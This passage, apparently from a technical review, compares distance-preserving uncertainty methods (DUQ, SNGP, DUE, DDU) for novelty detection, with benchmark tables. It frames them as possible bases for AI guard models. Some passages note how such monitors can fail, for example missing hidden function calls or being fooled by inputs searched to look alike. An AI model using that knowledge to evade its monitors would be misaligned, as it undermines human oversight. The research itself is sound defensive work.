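The "two moons" are two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 such points and plotted its certainty across the plane.

With the two-sided penalty, DUQ was certain on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else, including the gap between them. Without a penalty, it was also certain in regions very far from the data. The one-sided penalty was no improvement and left patches of high certainty extending from the crescents. Classification accuracy hardly depended on λ, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed these differences in certainty.

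An ensemble of ordinary networks did poorly here because its members all separated the classes with nearly the same diagonal line. They disagreed only near that line and were confident everywhere else. The MOOD ensemble of guard models had a similar problem, although its members also shared pretrained weights.

Good results on two moons did not reliably carry over to images. The researchers also tried a reversible network, which cannot discard information, and penalties on the features or the individual class scores instead of the total score. All of these could give good results on two moons. On larger datasets, the reversible network needed too much memory and never combined good accuracy with good detection. The other penalties gave unsatisfactory results, which the researchers attribute to noise from estimating the gradient with random projections. They had to estimate it because computing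 the exact gradient of a long list of outputs takes a lot of computation.

### Results on clothing and small photographs

The main experiments tested whether a network trained on Fashion-MNIST could detect handwritten digits as novel, and whether one trained on CIFAR-10 could do the same for photographs of house numbers. In both tests, the novelty is out-of-domain. The table shows the AUROC.

| Method | Clothing vs. digits | CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers |
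|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Likelihood ratio from generative models | 0.994 | 0.930 |

This was a strong result for a single classifier in 2020, but the penalty helped much more on CIFAR-10 than on clothing. On clothing, nearly all of the improvement over an ordinary classifier came from the centroids and kernel scores. The penalty added 0.007 to AUROC, about the size of the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10, DUQ without the penalty was worse than an ordinary classifier, and the penalty raised its AUROC by 0.066. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that images within a CIFAR-10 class vary more, so training pushes the network harder to merge them. The penalty also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%.

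The gain was smaller with a larger network. In their 2021 paper on feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues reran DUQ with a Wide ResNet and got an AUROC of 0.940, against 0.932 for an ordinary classifier. DUQ's accuracy was lower, at 94.9% against the classifier's 96.2%.

### Choosing the penalty weight

A developer has to choose λ without examples of the novelty the detector will face. Accuracy is no help, because it tends to favor no penalty. For the clothing network, the researchers used a third dataset, NotMNIST, which contains pictures of letters. It favored λ = 0.05, which was also the best value for digits, but only by a hair:

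| λ | Accuracy | AUROC on letters | AUROC on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

The four nonzero weights shown perform almost the same on letters, but a weight of 0.5 does worse than no penalty on digits. The researchers could easily have chosen a harmful weight by relying on the results for letters.

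For CIFAR-10, the researchers chose the penalty's weight, λ, without using novel images. They picked the value at which DUQ's uncertainty best separated its correct predictions from its mistakes on familiar images, and found that this value also led to good novelty detection. A monitor's developer could do the same, since the procedure needs only familiar data.

Later evidence makes that rule look less dependable. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), Postels, Segu and colleagues trained DUQ on handwritten digits with various penalty weights, then tested it on rotated digits. With stronger penalties, the uncertainty scores tended to be worse at identifying mistakes (a correlation of −0.83). On data like these, choosing λ by how well DUQ identifies its mistakes would favor a weak penalty or none.

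Postels and colleagues chose the penalty's weight, λ, for their main comparisons by minimizing the loss on validation data, and they list the best value for CIFAR-10 as 0. They therefore seem to have tested DUQ in the CIFAR-10 comparison without its defense against collapse. Their AUROC on house numbers, 0.843, is close to the original paper's 0.861 for DUQ without the penalty. This suggests that ordinary tuning can remove the penalty, but it is weak evidence about how well the penalty works.

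### Training costs and failures to converge

Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with each weight. DUQ's penalty contains a gradient with respect to the input, so training must also compute how that gradient changes with each weight. This roughly doubles the computation in the backward pass and takes extra memory.

On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 21 seconds for an ordinary classifier, 27 seconds for DUQ without the penalty, and 103 seconds for DUQ with it. An ensemble of five took 105 seconds per pass, so DUQ with the penalty was barely faster to train. At test time, DUQ was about 25% slower than a single classifier but about four times faster than the ensemble. Postels and colleagues measured a smaller training slowdown on newer hardware, at 3.68 milliseconds per image compared with 1.14.

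The method also had trouble with more classes. Postels and colleagues could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100, or on semantic segmentation, the task of labeling every pixel in an image. They attribute the CIFAR-100 failure to the centroids. With 100 classes, a batch of 128 images contains only about one image per class, so each centroid update is noisy.

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, also failed to get a usable model on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet-50, but they blame the gradient penalty. They replaced it with spectral normalization, which takes less compute and limits how far each layer can stretch its input. They then trained DUQ on top of a pretrained network and, after careful tuning, trained the whole network as well. Because they changed several things, their success does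 not show which diagnosis is right. The two groups may also have run into different problems.

The table compares their modified DUQ with an ensemble of five ordinary networks, again by AUROC.

| Familiar images | Novel images | Ensemble | DUQ on a pretrained network | DUQ, whole network trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.829 | 0.836 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.908 |
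| ImageNet | Artistic versions of ImageNet classes | 0.844 | 0.574 | 0.733 |
| ImageNet | Objects from other classes | 0.519 | 0.673 | 0.714 |

Training the whole network helped in every row, but the CIFAR-100 results were unstable, with standard deviations of 0.063 and 0.067 over three runs. The modified version no longer contains the gradient penalty, so none of these figures is evidence for it.

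A third group, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), also had trouble with ImageNet. Their *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* compared 19 methods and left only DUQ out of its ImageNet tests, because of "memory and stability issues". DUQ's separate weight matrix for each class probably accounts for some of the memory. At the size used for CIFAR-10, each matrix has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights. Ten classes need 2.6 million weights, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 262 million, more than 20 times as many as in the entire ResNet-18 that produced the CIFAR-10 features.

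DUQ's inventors had dropped the gradient penalty by 2021 because they found spectral normalization faster and more stable. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* also removes the penalty, but keeps DUQ's centroids and puts them on a network whose design guarantees both upper and lower Lipschitz bounds.

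## Spectral normalization with residual connections: SNGP and DUE

In 2020, Liu and colleagues introduced SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which replaces DUQ's gradient penalty with a direct limit on the network's weights. They objected that the penalty favors gradients of length 1, which can push g toward zero in the many modern networks built from blocks that compute x + g(x). When g is zero, the block passes its input through unchanged and learns nothing.

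### How a residual block preserves distances

An ordinary layer replaces its input with something new. A residual block keeps the input and adds a correction to it:

f(x) = x + g(x)

Here g is one or more ordinary layers. ResNets and transformers both consist mostly of such blocks.

Suppose that g can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor α, so ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ α‖x − x′‖. The two outputs differ by

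f(x) − f(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The second part is at most α times as long as the first. At one extreme it points straight against the first part and cancels a fraction α of it. At the other it points the same way and adds that fraction. Therefore

(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖

If α is below 1, the left side is positive and the block is bi-Lipschitz. Each block's output is the next block's input, so the factors multiply. A stack of n blocks has L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ.

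This bound covers every input and every direction, whereas DUQ's penalty acts only at the training points and controls only the total length of the gradient. The bound depends on the residual connection, because without one, a limit on stretching would not prevent collapse, just as a one-sided gradient penalty does not.

The guarantee becomes weak very quickly as blocks accumulate. These are the factors for ten blocks:

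| α | Lower bound L₁ | Upper bound L₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |

After ten blocks with α = 0.5, two inputs that are 100 apart are certain to have features at least 0.098 apart. With α = 0.9, the guaranteed minimum distance is 0.00000001. To guarantee even half the original distance, α could be no larger than 0.067, which would leave g little room to learn.

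A network can reach the lower bound. In the earlier example with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 100), each block could subtract 90% of the second number, and ten blocks would shrink the difference from 100 to 0.00000001. But training puts less pressure on a residual network to do this. In the linear classifier, weight decay erased the second number by shrinking its weight. In a residual block, weight decay shrinks g, and a block with g = 0 passes the second number through unchanged. Residual connections may therefore protect features even without a limit on g.

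### Computing the limit

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector, and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). Adding the constant doesn't change the distance between two vectors, and ReLU never increases it. So the layer can stretch distances by at most the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector.

Computing this norm exactly after every training step would be slow, so programs estimate it by power iteration. They take a random vector, multiply it by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescale the result to length 1. Each round turns the vector further toward the direction that W stretches most. For example, if W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, its norm is 3, and it lengthens the starting vector (0.71, 0.71) by a factor of 2.15. One round turns that vector into (0.9996, 0.028), which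 W lengthens by a factor of 2.999. Because the weights change only slightly between training steps, the program reuses the vector at the next step, and Liu and colleagues found one round per step sufficient.

If the estimate λ̂ is above a chosen limit c, spectral normalization replaces W with c·W/λ̂. Otherwise it leaves W unchanged. With c = 0.9, it would multiply the matrix in the example by 0.3, and the two stretching factors would become 0.9 and 0.15.

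The limit is less exact in real image networks. For most convolutions, the layers that slide small filters across an image, the usual program can underestimate the norm. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel of the features, can also stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured scaling factors of up to about 12 in trained networks, and 95% of the channels had a factor above 1. SNGP limits only the convolutions in its image networks, while their method, DUE, also limits batch normalization.

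### What the Gaussian-process layer adds

Preserved distances are useful only if the output layer responds to them. An ordinary output layer becomes more confident as an input moves away from the boundary between classes. An input unlike any training data can be far from that boundary, and the network will then classify it with near certainty.

SNGP replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares an input with the training examples and gives a variance along with each prediction. It measures the similarity of two feature vectors h and h′ as

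k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

With one noise-free training example at a distance r, the variance is 1 − exp(−r²). It is 0 at the example, 0.22 at r = 0.5, 0.63 at r = 1 and 0.98 at r = 2. The predicted score also moves toward zero as r grows, so the class probabilities become more equal.

An exact Gaussian process must invert a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. For 50,000 images, that is 2.5 billion entries. SNGP uses an approximation, described most fully in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022):

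1. It converts the features h into D new numbers, φ = √(2/D)·cos(Ah + b), usually with D = 1,024. The matrix A and vector b are random and never change. The product φ·φ′ for two inputs is approximately k(h, h′).
2. It trains an ordinary linear layer on φ, together with the rest of the network.
3. In the last pass through the training data, it computes Σ⁻¹ = I + the sum of p(1 − p)·φφᵀ over all examples, where p is the predicted probability.
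4. For a new input, the variance is v = φᵀΣφ. The network divides its raw scores by √(1 + πv/8) before converting them to probabilities, so a large variance lowers its confidence.

van Amersfoort and colleagues object to the first step. A model with a fixed number of random features has a fixed number of coefficients, and enough data will determine all of them. The variance then falls everywhere, including places with no data. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the data, SNGP was very uncertain inside the gap after training on 1,000 points. After a million points, it was as certain there as it was near the data. This was only a toy problem, but guard models train on large datasets, so a developer would need to check for the effect.

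### SNGP on images

The 2022 paper tests each of SNGP's two parts separately in a Wide ResNet. The table gives AUROC averaged over ten training runs, with the familiar images named first.

| Network | CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs. house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs. CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
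| Gaussian process only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 |

SNGP barely reduces accuracy, from 95.8% to 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 80.3% on CIFAR-100. Nearly all of its improvement in detecting novel images comes from the Gaussian process. Spectral normalization alone doesn't improve detection, and adding it to the Gaussian process changes AUROC by between −0.004 and +0.011. The largest of those changes is smaller than the variation between runs. SNGP also helps much less when the novel images are photographs of other objects, and the ensemble does better on those.

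Spectral normalization looked better in the 2020 paper, which reported the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC, this metric depends on the proportion of novel images in the test. For distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.781 for an ordinary network, 0.974 with spectral normalization alone, 0.976 with the Gaussian process alone and 0.990 with both. The 2020 paper also used a novelty score that depended on the total size of the network's raw outputs, whereas the 2022 table uses the confidence in the top class. Spectral normalization may help mainly with the kind of score used in 2020.

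A test on bacterial DNA comes closer to in-domain novelty. Liu and colleagues trained a network to recognize ten classes of bacteria and tested it on 60 classes discovered later. AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.658 with spectral normalization alone and to 0.672 with the full method, about the same as an ensemble's 0.671. All these detectors are weak. The gain from spectral normalization is hard to attribute to the distance bound, because this network had only one convolution and one dense layer, with no residual connections.

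Researchers had trouble running DUQ on ImageNet. SNGP reached 76.1% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary network, and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.2 to 1.3 percentage points.

SNGP slows the network down. In the 2020 tests, classifying an image took 3.9 milliseconds with an ordinary network, 6.3 with SNGP, 8.7 with DUQ and 38.1 with the ensemble of ten.

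### SNGP on unsupported chatbot requests

Liu and colleagues also tested SNGP on text, using BERT, the 2018 Google language model that RoBERTa is based on. They fine-tuned it on the 150 intents in CLINC150 and tested whether it could detect requests that fit none of them. The running times come from the 2020 paper.

| Model | Accuracy on supported requests | AUROC | Milliseconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
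| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 0.897 | 10.4 |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 0.922 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian process only | 95.9% | 0.941 | 18.9 |
| SNGP (both) | 96.6% | 0.969 | 17.4 |
| Ensemble of ten | 97.5% | 0.964 | 84.5 |

Both parts of the method contribute here, and SNGP detects unsupported requests as well as an ensemble that takes almost five times as long. Some of SNGP's slowdown may be avoidable because the weights don't change after training, so a program could normalize them once and store the result.

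The result is encouraging for text monitors, but it does not show that spectral normalization can protect a language model's features. Liu and colleagues applied it only to BERT's pooler, a single layer between the transformer and the output. They left the transformer layers alone because they found that BERT already preserved distances after pretraining, and that constraining those layers further might reduce its accuracy. The distance bound does not apply to the pooler because it has no residual connection.

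Good detection of new intents does not require spectral normalization or a Gaussian-process output. Podolskiy and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.984 on CLINC150 by applying Mahalanobis distance to an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. Their result does not show which detector is better, because RoBERTa is a stronger model than BERT.

### Why DUE's training objective rewards collapse

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) is van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2021 successor to DUQ. It uses deep kernel learning, which trains a neural network and a Gaussian process together. Earlier deep kernel learning methods were accurate but often estimated uncertainty poorly, and van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute this to the methods' training objective.

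The objective has one term for how well the model fits the data and another that penalizes complexity. By the end of training, the first term is roughly constant, so the network can improve only by reducing the second:

log |K + σ²I|

K is the table of similarities k(f(x), f(x′)) between all pairs of training inputs, σ² is the noise in the data, I is the identity matrix and the vertical bars mean the determinant. With only two training inputs of similarity k, the determinant is (1 + σ²)² − k². Let σ² be 0.1:

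| Similarity k | Determinant | Penalty (its logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| 1 | 0.21 | −1.56 |

The penalty is lowest when both inputs have the same features, so training favors merging inputs wherever the labels allow it. The determinant contains only training inputs, so it does not directly reward mapping a novel input onto them. But a network that compresses its training data may also compress the rest of the input space, which can give a novel input the same features as training data, as with the star in the earlier demonstration.

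DUE also limits the squeezing with residual connections and spectral normalization. Its Gaussian process summarizes the training set with a few artificial examples, called inducing points, instead of using SNGP's random features. DUE learns the positions of these points during training, and ten were enough for CIFAR-10. One pass through the training data took 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 1 minute 43 seconds for an ordinary classifier, so DUE avoids the large slowdown caused by DUQ's penalty.

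### The rise from 0.498 to 0.959

To measure the effect of the constraints, van Amersfoort and colleagues ran two earlier deep-kernel methods, SV-DKL and GPDNN, with and without them. GPDNN with the constraints is DUE. The task was again to detect house numbers after training on CIFAR-10.

| Method | AUROC without | AUROC with | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
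| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

Without the constraints, SV-DKL did no better than guessing. However, the unconstrained version used VGG-19, a 2014 design without residual connections, while the constrained one used a Wide ResNet with spectral normalization. The Wide ResNet is also a better classifier, as the accuracies show. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of spectral normalization from that of the architecture. The choice of Gaussian process also mattered a lot, since GPDNN scored 0.876 on the same VGG-19.

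A fairer baseline is the same paper's ordinary Wide ResNet classifier, which has no spectral normalization or Gaussian process. DUE's AUROC is 0.026 higher than that network's 0.932, but its accuracy is 0.6 points lower. SNGP and DUQ both scored 0.940, and an ensemble of five models scored 0.967.

The best control would be a Wide ResNet with DUE's Gaussian process but no spectral normalization. SNGP's 2022 results include a similar model, a Wide ResNet with SNGP's Gaussian process, which scored 0.964 on this task without spectral normalization and 0.960 with it. If DUE's Gaussian process behaves similarly, most of the rise from 0.498 to 0.959 came from changing the architecture. That would still partly support the theory, because residual connections are half of the proposed constraint.

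DUE did well in a test where an expert handles the most uncertain cases, an arrangement that a monitor's developer might also use. The task was to predict how much individual infants would benefit from a health and development program. When the researchers referred the most uncertain 10% of cases to the expert, DUE's error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when they referred 10% at random. For an ensemble of five models, the errors were 0.76 and 1.14. The dataset has only about 750 records, and this experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalization.

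### Why these networks cannot be bi-Lipschitz

Smith, Huang and colleagues showed in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) that the distance bound does not apply to the image networks that SNGP and DUE use. Three of DUE's five authors co-wrote the paper.

Their first objection is that the derivation adds g(x) to x, so a block's input and output must be the same size, but image networks shrink their input. DUE's Wide ResNet, for example, reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features. Smith and colleagues prove that no function from n dimensions to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz function gives every input its own output and is continuous in both directions, which a classical theorem of topology rules out when the output has fewer dimensions than the input.

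A more concrete argument shows how to find different inputs that the network gives nearly the same features. Around any image, the 640 features can respond to at most 640 independent directions of change. That leaves at least 2,432 directions in which a step of length ε changes the features only in proportion to ε². N such steps can move the image by up to Nε but change the features by only about Nε². Ignoring the constant of proportionality, a thousand steps of 0.01 can move the image by 10 and the features by about 0.1, while 100,000 steps of 0.0001 can move the image just as far and the features by only about 0.001.

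The theorem covers every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like static. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways, so a network could still preserve the distances between them. Liu and colleagues accepted the point in 2022, adding the condition of equal dimensions to their proposition and writing that strictly preserving distance is impossible in practice and probably undesirable.

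The second objection is that the limits used in practice are above 1. SNGP set c = 6 for its Wide ResNet and DUE set c = 3, because lower limits made the networks less accurate. With α = 3, the lower bound is 1 − 3 = −2, which guarantees nothing. This limit also permits g(x) = −x, which makes the block output zero for every input. If a block contains two convolutions, each with a limit of 6, the limit for g is 36, before counting batch normalization.

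Smith and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different limits. The last two columns give the AUROC for detecting each kind of novel image.

| Limit c | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.5% | 0.935 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 95.8% | 0.941 | 0.897 |
| 6 | 95.5% | 0.930 | 0.892 |
| No limit | 95.5% | 0.956 | 0.902 |

The network without spectral normalization was the best at detecting both house numbers and CIFAR-100 images. The differences on house numbers are within the variation between runs, but the strictest limit clearly worsened detection on CIFAR-100. The researchers included these figures only to show that their networks were reasonable, and the networks lacked the Gaussian-process layer that SNGP and DUE depend on. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that the limit by itself improves detection, which agrees with SNGP's 2022 results. Inventors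 of SNGP or DUE helped produce both sets of results, so neither is independent, but they had little reason to understate a benefit.

### Low-frequency differences can survive

Smith and colleagues then looked for a weaker property that could explain why the methods work. You can write any image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up the fine detail. When a network shrinks an image, it in effect applies an ordinary layer and then throws away some of the pixels, such as every second one. Take three rows of eight pixels:

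```
                 before                     after
fine stripes     1 -1  1 -1  1 -1  1 -1     1  1  1  1
plain            1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1     1  1  1  1
broad stripes    1  1  1  1 -1 -1 -1 -1     1  1 -1 -1
```

The fine stripes become identical to the plain row, but the broad stripes stay distinct. So shrinking destroys high-frequency differences and can leave low-frequency ones intact.

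It remains to show that the residual blocks preserve the low frequencies up to that point. Let H(x) be the image x with its high frequencies removed. Smith and colleagues prove that, for a block in which g stretches distances by at most α < 1,

‖H(f(x)) − H(f(y))‖ ≥ (1 − α)‖H(x) − H(y)‖

This is the original lower bound, restricted to low frequencies. Convolutions and batch normalization are easy to handle because they do not mix frequencies. The ReLU does mix them, so the proof also requires the low-frequency band to contain more of the difference between the two images than any other band of the same width, both at the input and before each ReLU in the network. The network must also filter out high frequencies before it discards pixels, or those frequencies will reappear as low ones, as the fine stripes did.

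Even under these conditions, the guarantee is weak because the factors from each block multiply. Ten blocks with α = 0.9 could reduce a low-frequency difference to a ten-billionth of its size.

The condition on frequencies often failed. With a limit of 0.9, it held for 86% of clothing images but for only 18% to 48% of the feature maps inside the network. Even so, for every limit below 1, g shrank the low-frequency distance between every pair of images tested, which is what the lower bound requires. On CIFAR-10, this was true in every block, with or without a limit. The low-frequency argument may therefore explain why residual networks preserve some distances, but on CIFAR-10 it does not show that spectral normalization helps. On handwritten digits without a limit, g shrank the low-frequency distance for only 60% of pairs in the first block.

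Smith and colleagues also searched for failures deliberately, by changing a CIFAR-10 image step by step in directions that hardly affected the features. With a limit of 0.9, they moved the image by about 4.5. The features moved by 0.90 when the search used only high frequencies and by 0.63 when it used only low ones. The theory predicts the opposite, that low-frequency changes should move the features more. The prediction held only when they enforced the condition by filtering out high frequencies after every block, which made the network much less accurate. A monitor that detects ordinary novel inputs this way could therefore still fail against a user who searches for inputs it can't tell apart.

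### What could replace low frequencies in text

The objection about dimension applies to a transformer monitor as a whole, though not to its individual blocks, which all have the same width. A guard model typically reads a long conversation and bases its decision on the features of one token, which is a 300-fold reduction in dimension if the conversation has 300 tokens. Strictly speaking, the theorem covers only continuous inputs. There are finitely many texts of a given length, so a network could give each one different features, but nothing ensures that those features would be far enough apart to be useful.

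In text, the nearest equivalent of a low-frequency difference may be one that runs through a whole conversation, such as a difference in language, topic or tone. Averaging features over all the tokens is a low-pass filter, because it removes variation from token to token. The MOOD results fit the analogy, since the monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations but caught few of the hidden function calls. If the analogy is right, preserving the low frequencies of text would keep the wrong information for detecting lies that depend on only a few words.

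Liu and colleagues illustrate this problem with the word "not", which barely changes the text of a sentence but can reverse its meaning. Suppose two sentences are 20 times as far apart in meaning as in wording. A network that preserves at least a fraction L₁ of the distance in wording is then guaranteed to preserve only L₁/20 of the distance in meaning. The guarantee gets weaker as the difference in meaning grows relative to the difference in wording.

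They suggest two other ways to teach a network which differences matter. One is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data. A developer could pair each sentence with a paraphrase, which should have similar features, and with a version containing "not", which should have different ones. In the test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, a standard image augmentation method raised the AUROC of the network with only a Gaussian process from 0.964 to 0.978. This was a larger gain than spectral normalization gave. In a guard model, augmentation would preserve only the differences that the developer thought to include.

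The other is pretraining, in which a language model learns from a large body of text which words and sentences are alike. Liu and colleagues relied on it when they left BERT's transformer layers unconstrained. Other researchers have since trained transformers with limits on all their layers, with some loss of performance. But limiting stretching cannot by itself teach a model that "not" matters more than most other words.

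## A simple detector on regularized features, and independent tests: DDU

DUQ and SNGP each combine a regularized network with a specialized output layer. Mukhoti and colleagues suspected that most of the benefit came from the regularization, and that a much simpler detector could replace the specialized layer. Their 2021 method, DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. DDU is the closest of the methods built to preserve distances to the Mahalanobis detector that Feng and colleagues put on a guard model.

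### One Gaussian per class

A Gaussian describes a cloud of points by its center and its covariance matrix. After training, DDU passes the training images through the network once more and computes the center μ_c and covariance Σ_c of the features in each class c. For a new input with features z, it computes the density

q(z) = π₁·q₁(z) + π₂·q₂(z) + …

where π_c is the share of training images in class c, and

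log q_c(z) = −½·d_c(z)² − ½·log|Σ_c| − constant

Here d_c(z) is the Mahalanobis distance from z to the center of class c. Inputs with a low density count as novel.

With only one class, the last two terms are the same for every input, so DDU ranks inputs exactly as Mahalanobis distance does. MOOD is such a case, since it uses one center for all the safe conversations. Transformers already have residual connections, so a guard model with a Mahalanobis detector lacks only DDU's spectral normalization.

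DDU gives each class its own covariance, which matters when there are several classes. Take a single feature and two equally common classes, one centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the other centered on 10 with a standard deviation of 3. An input at 4 is two standard deviations from the second class and has a density of 0.0091. An input at −3 is three standard deviations from the first class and has a density of 0.0022, so DDU treats it as more novel. Lee and colleagues' detector, which gives every class the same covariance, would treat 4 as more novel, because it is farther than −3 from the nearest center, 0.

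Estimating a separate covariance for each class also takes more data. The Wide ResNet has 640 features, and CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. Five hundred points can vary in at most 499 directions, so each class has at least 141 directions in which its measured variance is zero. Inverting the covariance matrix then requires adding the small constant that can hide signs of novelty.

DDU takes little compute to run. Postels and colleagues timed it at 0.49 milliseconds per image, against 0.36 for an ordinary classifier. But training took about twice as long as usual.

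### Ambiguous inputs and novel ones

A digit that could be a 4 or a 9 should make a classifier unsure, but it is not novel. DDU therefore uses the density to measure novelty and the entropy of the class probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, to measure ambiguity. Entropy alone cannot reliably measure both. Mukhoti and colleagues show that networks trained on the same data from different starting weights can have high or low entropy on the same novel input.

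The DDU paper tested the two scores, entropy and density, on a mixture of ordinary and deliberately ambiguous digits, with pictures of clothing as the novel inputs. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 in all three networks, because ambiguous digits and clothing got similar scores. Density reached 0.999 in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization, but only 0.890 in a VGG-16 and 0.714 in LeNet, a small network from the 1990s. VGG-16 and LeNet lack residual connections, but they also differ from the ResNet in many other ways, so the lack of residual connections may not explain their lower results.

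The density also provides a test for feature collapse. Inputs with identical features have identical densities, so if every novel image has a lower density than every familiar one, no novel image shares its features with a familiar one. The clothing images passed this test in the ResNet. Failing it would not prove collapse, since quite different features can have the same density.

### Results on small photographs

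The main comparison uses a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over 25 runs, and the last three columns show AUROC for each kind of novel image. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs of 200 kinds of object.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
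| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU detects novel images about as well as an ensemble of five networks, without losing accuracy. In this comparison, neither DUQ nor SNGP improves on the ordinary network at detecting images of house numbers, although the papers that introduced them reported improvements on the same task. Results in this field commonly differ between laboratories, often by more than they differ between methods.

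With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, DDU had an AUROC of 0.875 on house numbers, compared with 0.795 for the ensemble, and the two tied on Tiny ImageNet. With ImageNet as the familiar data, Mukhoti and colleagues used ImageNet-O as the novel inputs, a set of images chosen because classifiers confidently mislabel them. DDU reached only 0.594 with a ResNet-50, which was still better than an ensemble of three, at 0.555 with its best score.

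### What spectral normalization adds

The comparison above mixes two changes, the density score and the regularizer. An appendix to the paper separates them by running both scores on Wide ResNets trained with and without spectral normalization (SN).

| Familiar vs. novel | Entropy, no SN | Entropy, SN | Density, no SN | Density, SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs. house numbers | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
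| CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 vs. house numbers | 0.774 | 0.854 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100 vs. Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.781 | 0.831 |

On CIFAR-10, spectral normalization adds 0.018 to the density score's AUROC for house numbers and about 0.004 for photographs of other objects. It adds 0.050 in the last row, where the task is telling Tiny ImageNet from CIFAR-100, and this moves density from worse than entropy to slightly better. That gain is too large to be explained by variation between runs, and it is the best evidence in the literature on these methods that the regularizer helps with novelty close to the training data.

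This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, though. Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that spectral normalization did not change how well an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100 detected house numbers, but here it raises the entropy score on that task by 0.080. DDU also makes minor changes to the ResNet design to increase its sensitivity. If the networks without spectral normalization lacked those changes too, the changes may explain part of the increase.

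Mukhoti and colleagues attribute more to the residual connections. Without spectral normalization, the density score's AUROC on house numbers was 0.961 in the Wide ResNet and 0.893 in VGG-16. Adding spectral normalization to VGG-16 barely changed its result, as the theory predicts for a network without residual connections. But the Wide ResNet may simply be a better network, since its advantage was even larger with entropy (0.944 against 0.858), which does not use distances between features.

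### Ranking errors under gradual shifts

Postels and colleagues (2022) tested these methods on a different task. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then corrupted the test images in 15 ways, such as adding noise or motion blur, at five levels of severity. They checked whether each method's uncertainty was higher when the classifier was wrong. They call this calibration, but it depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

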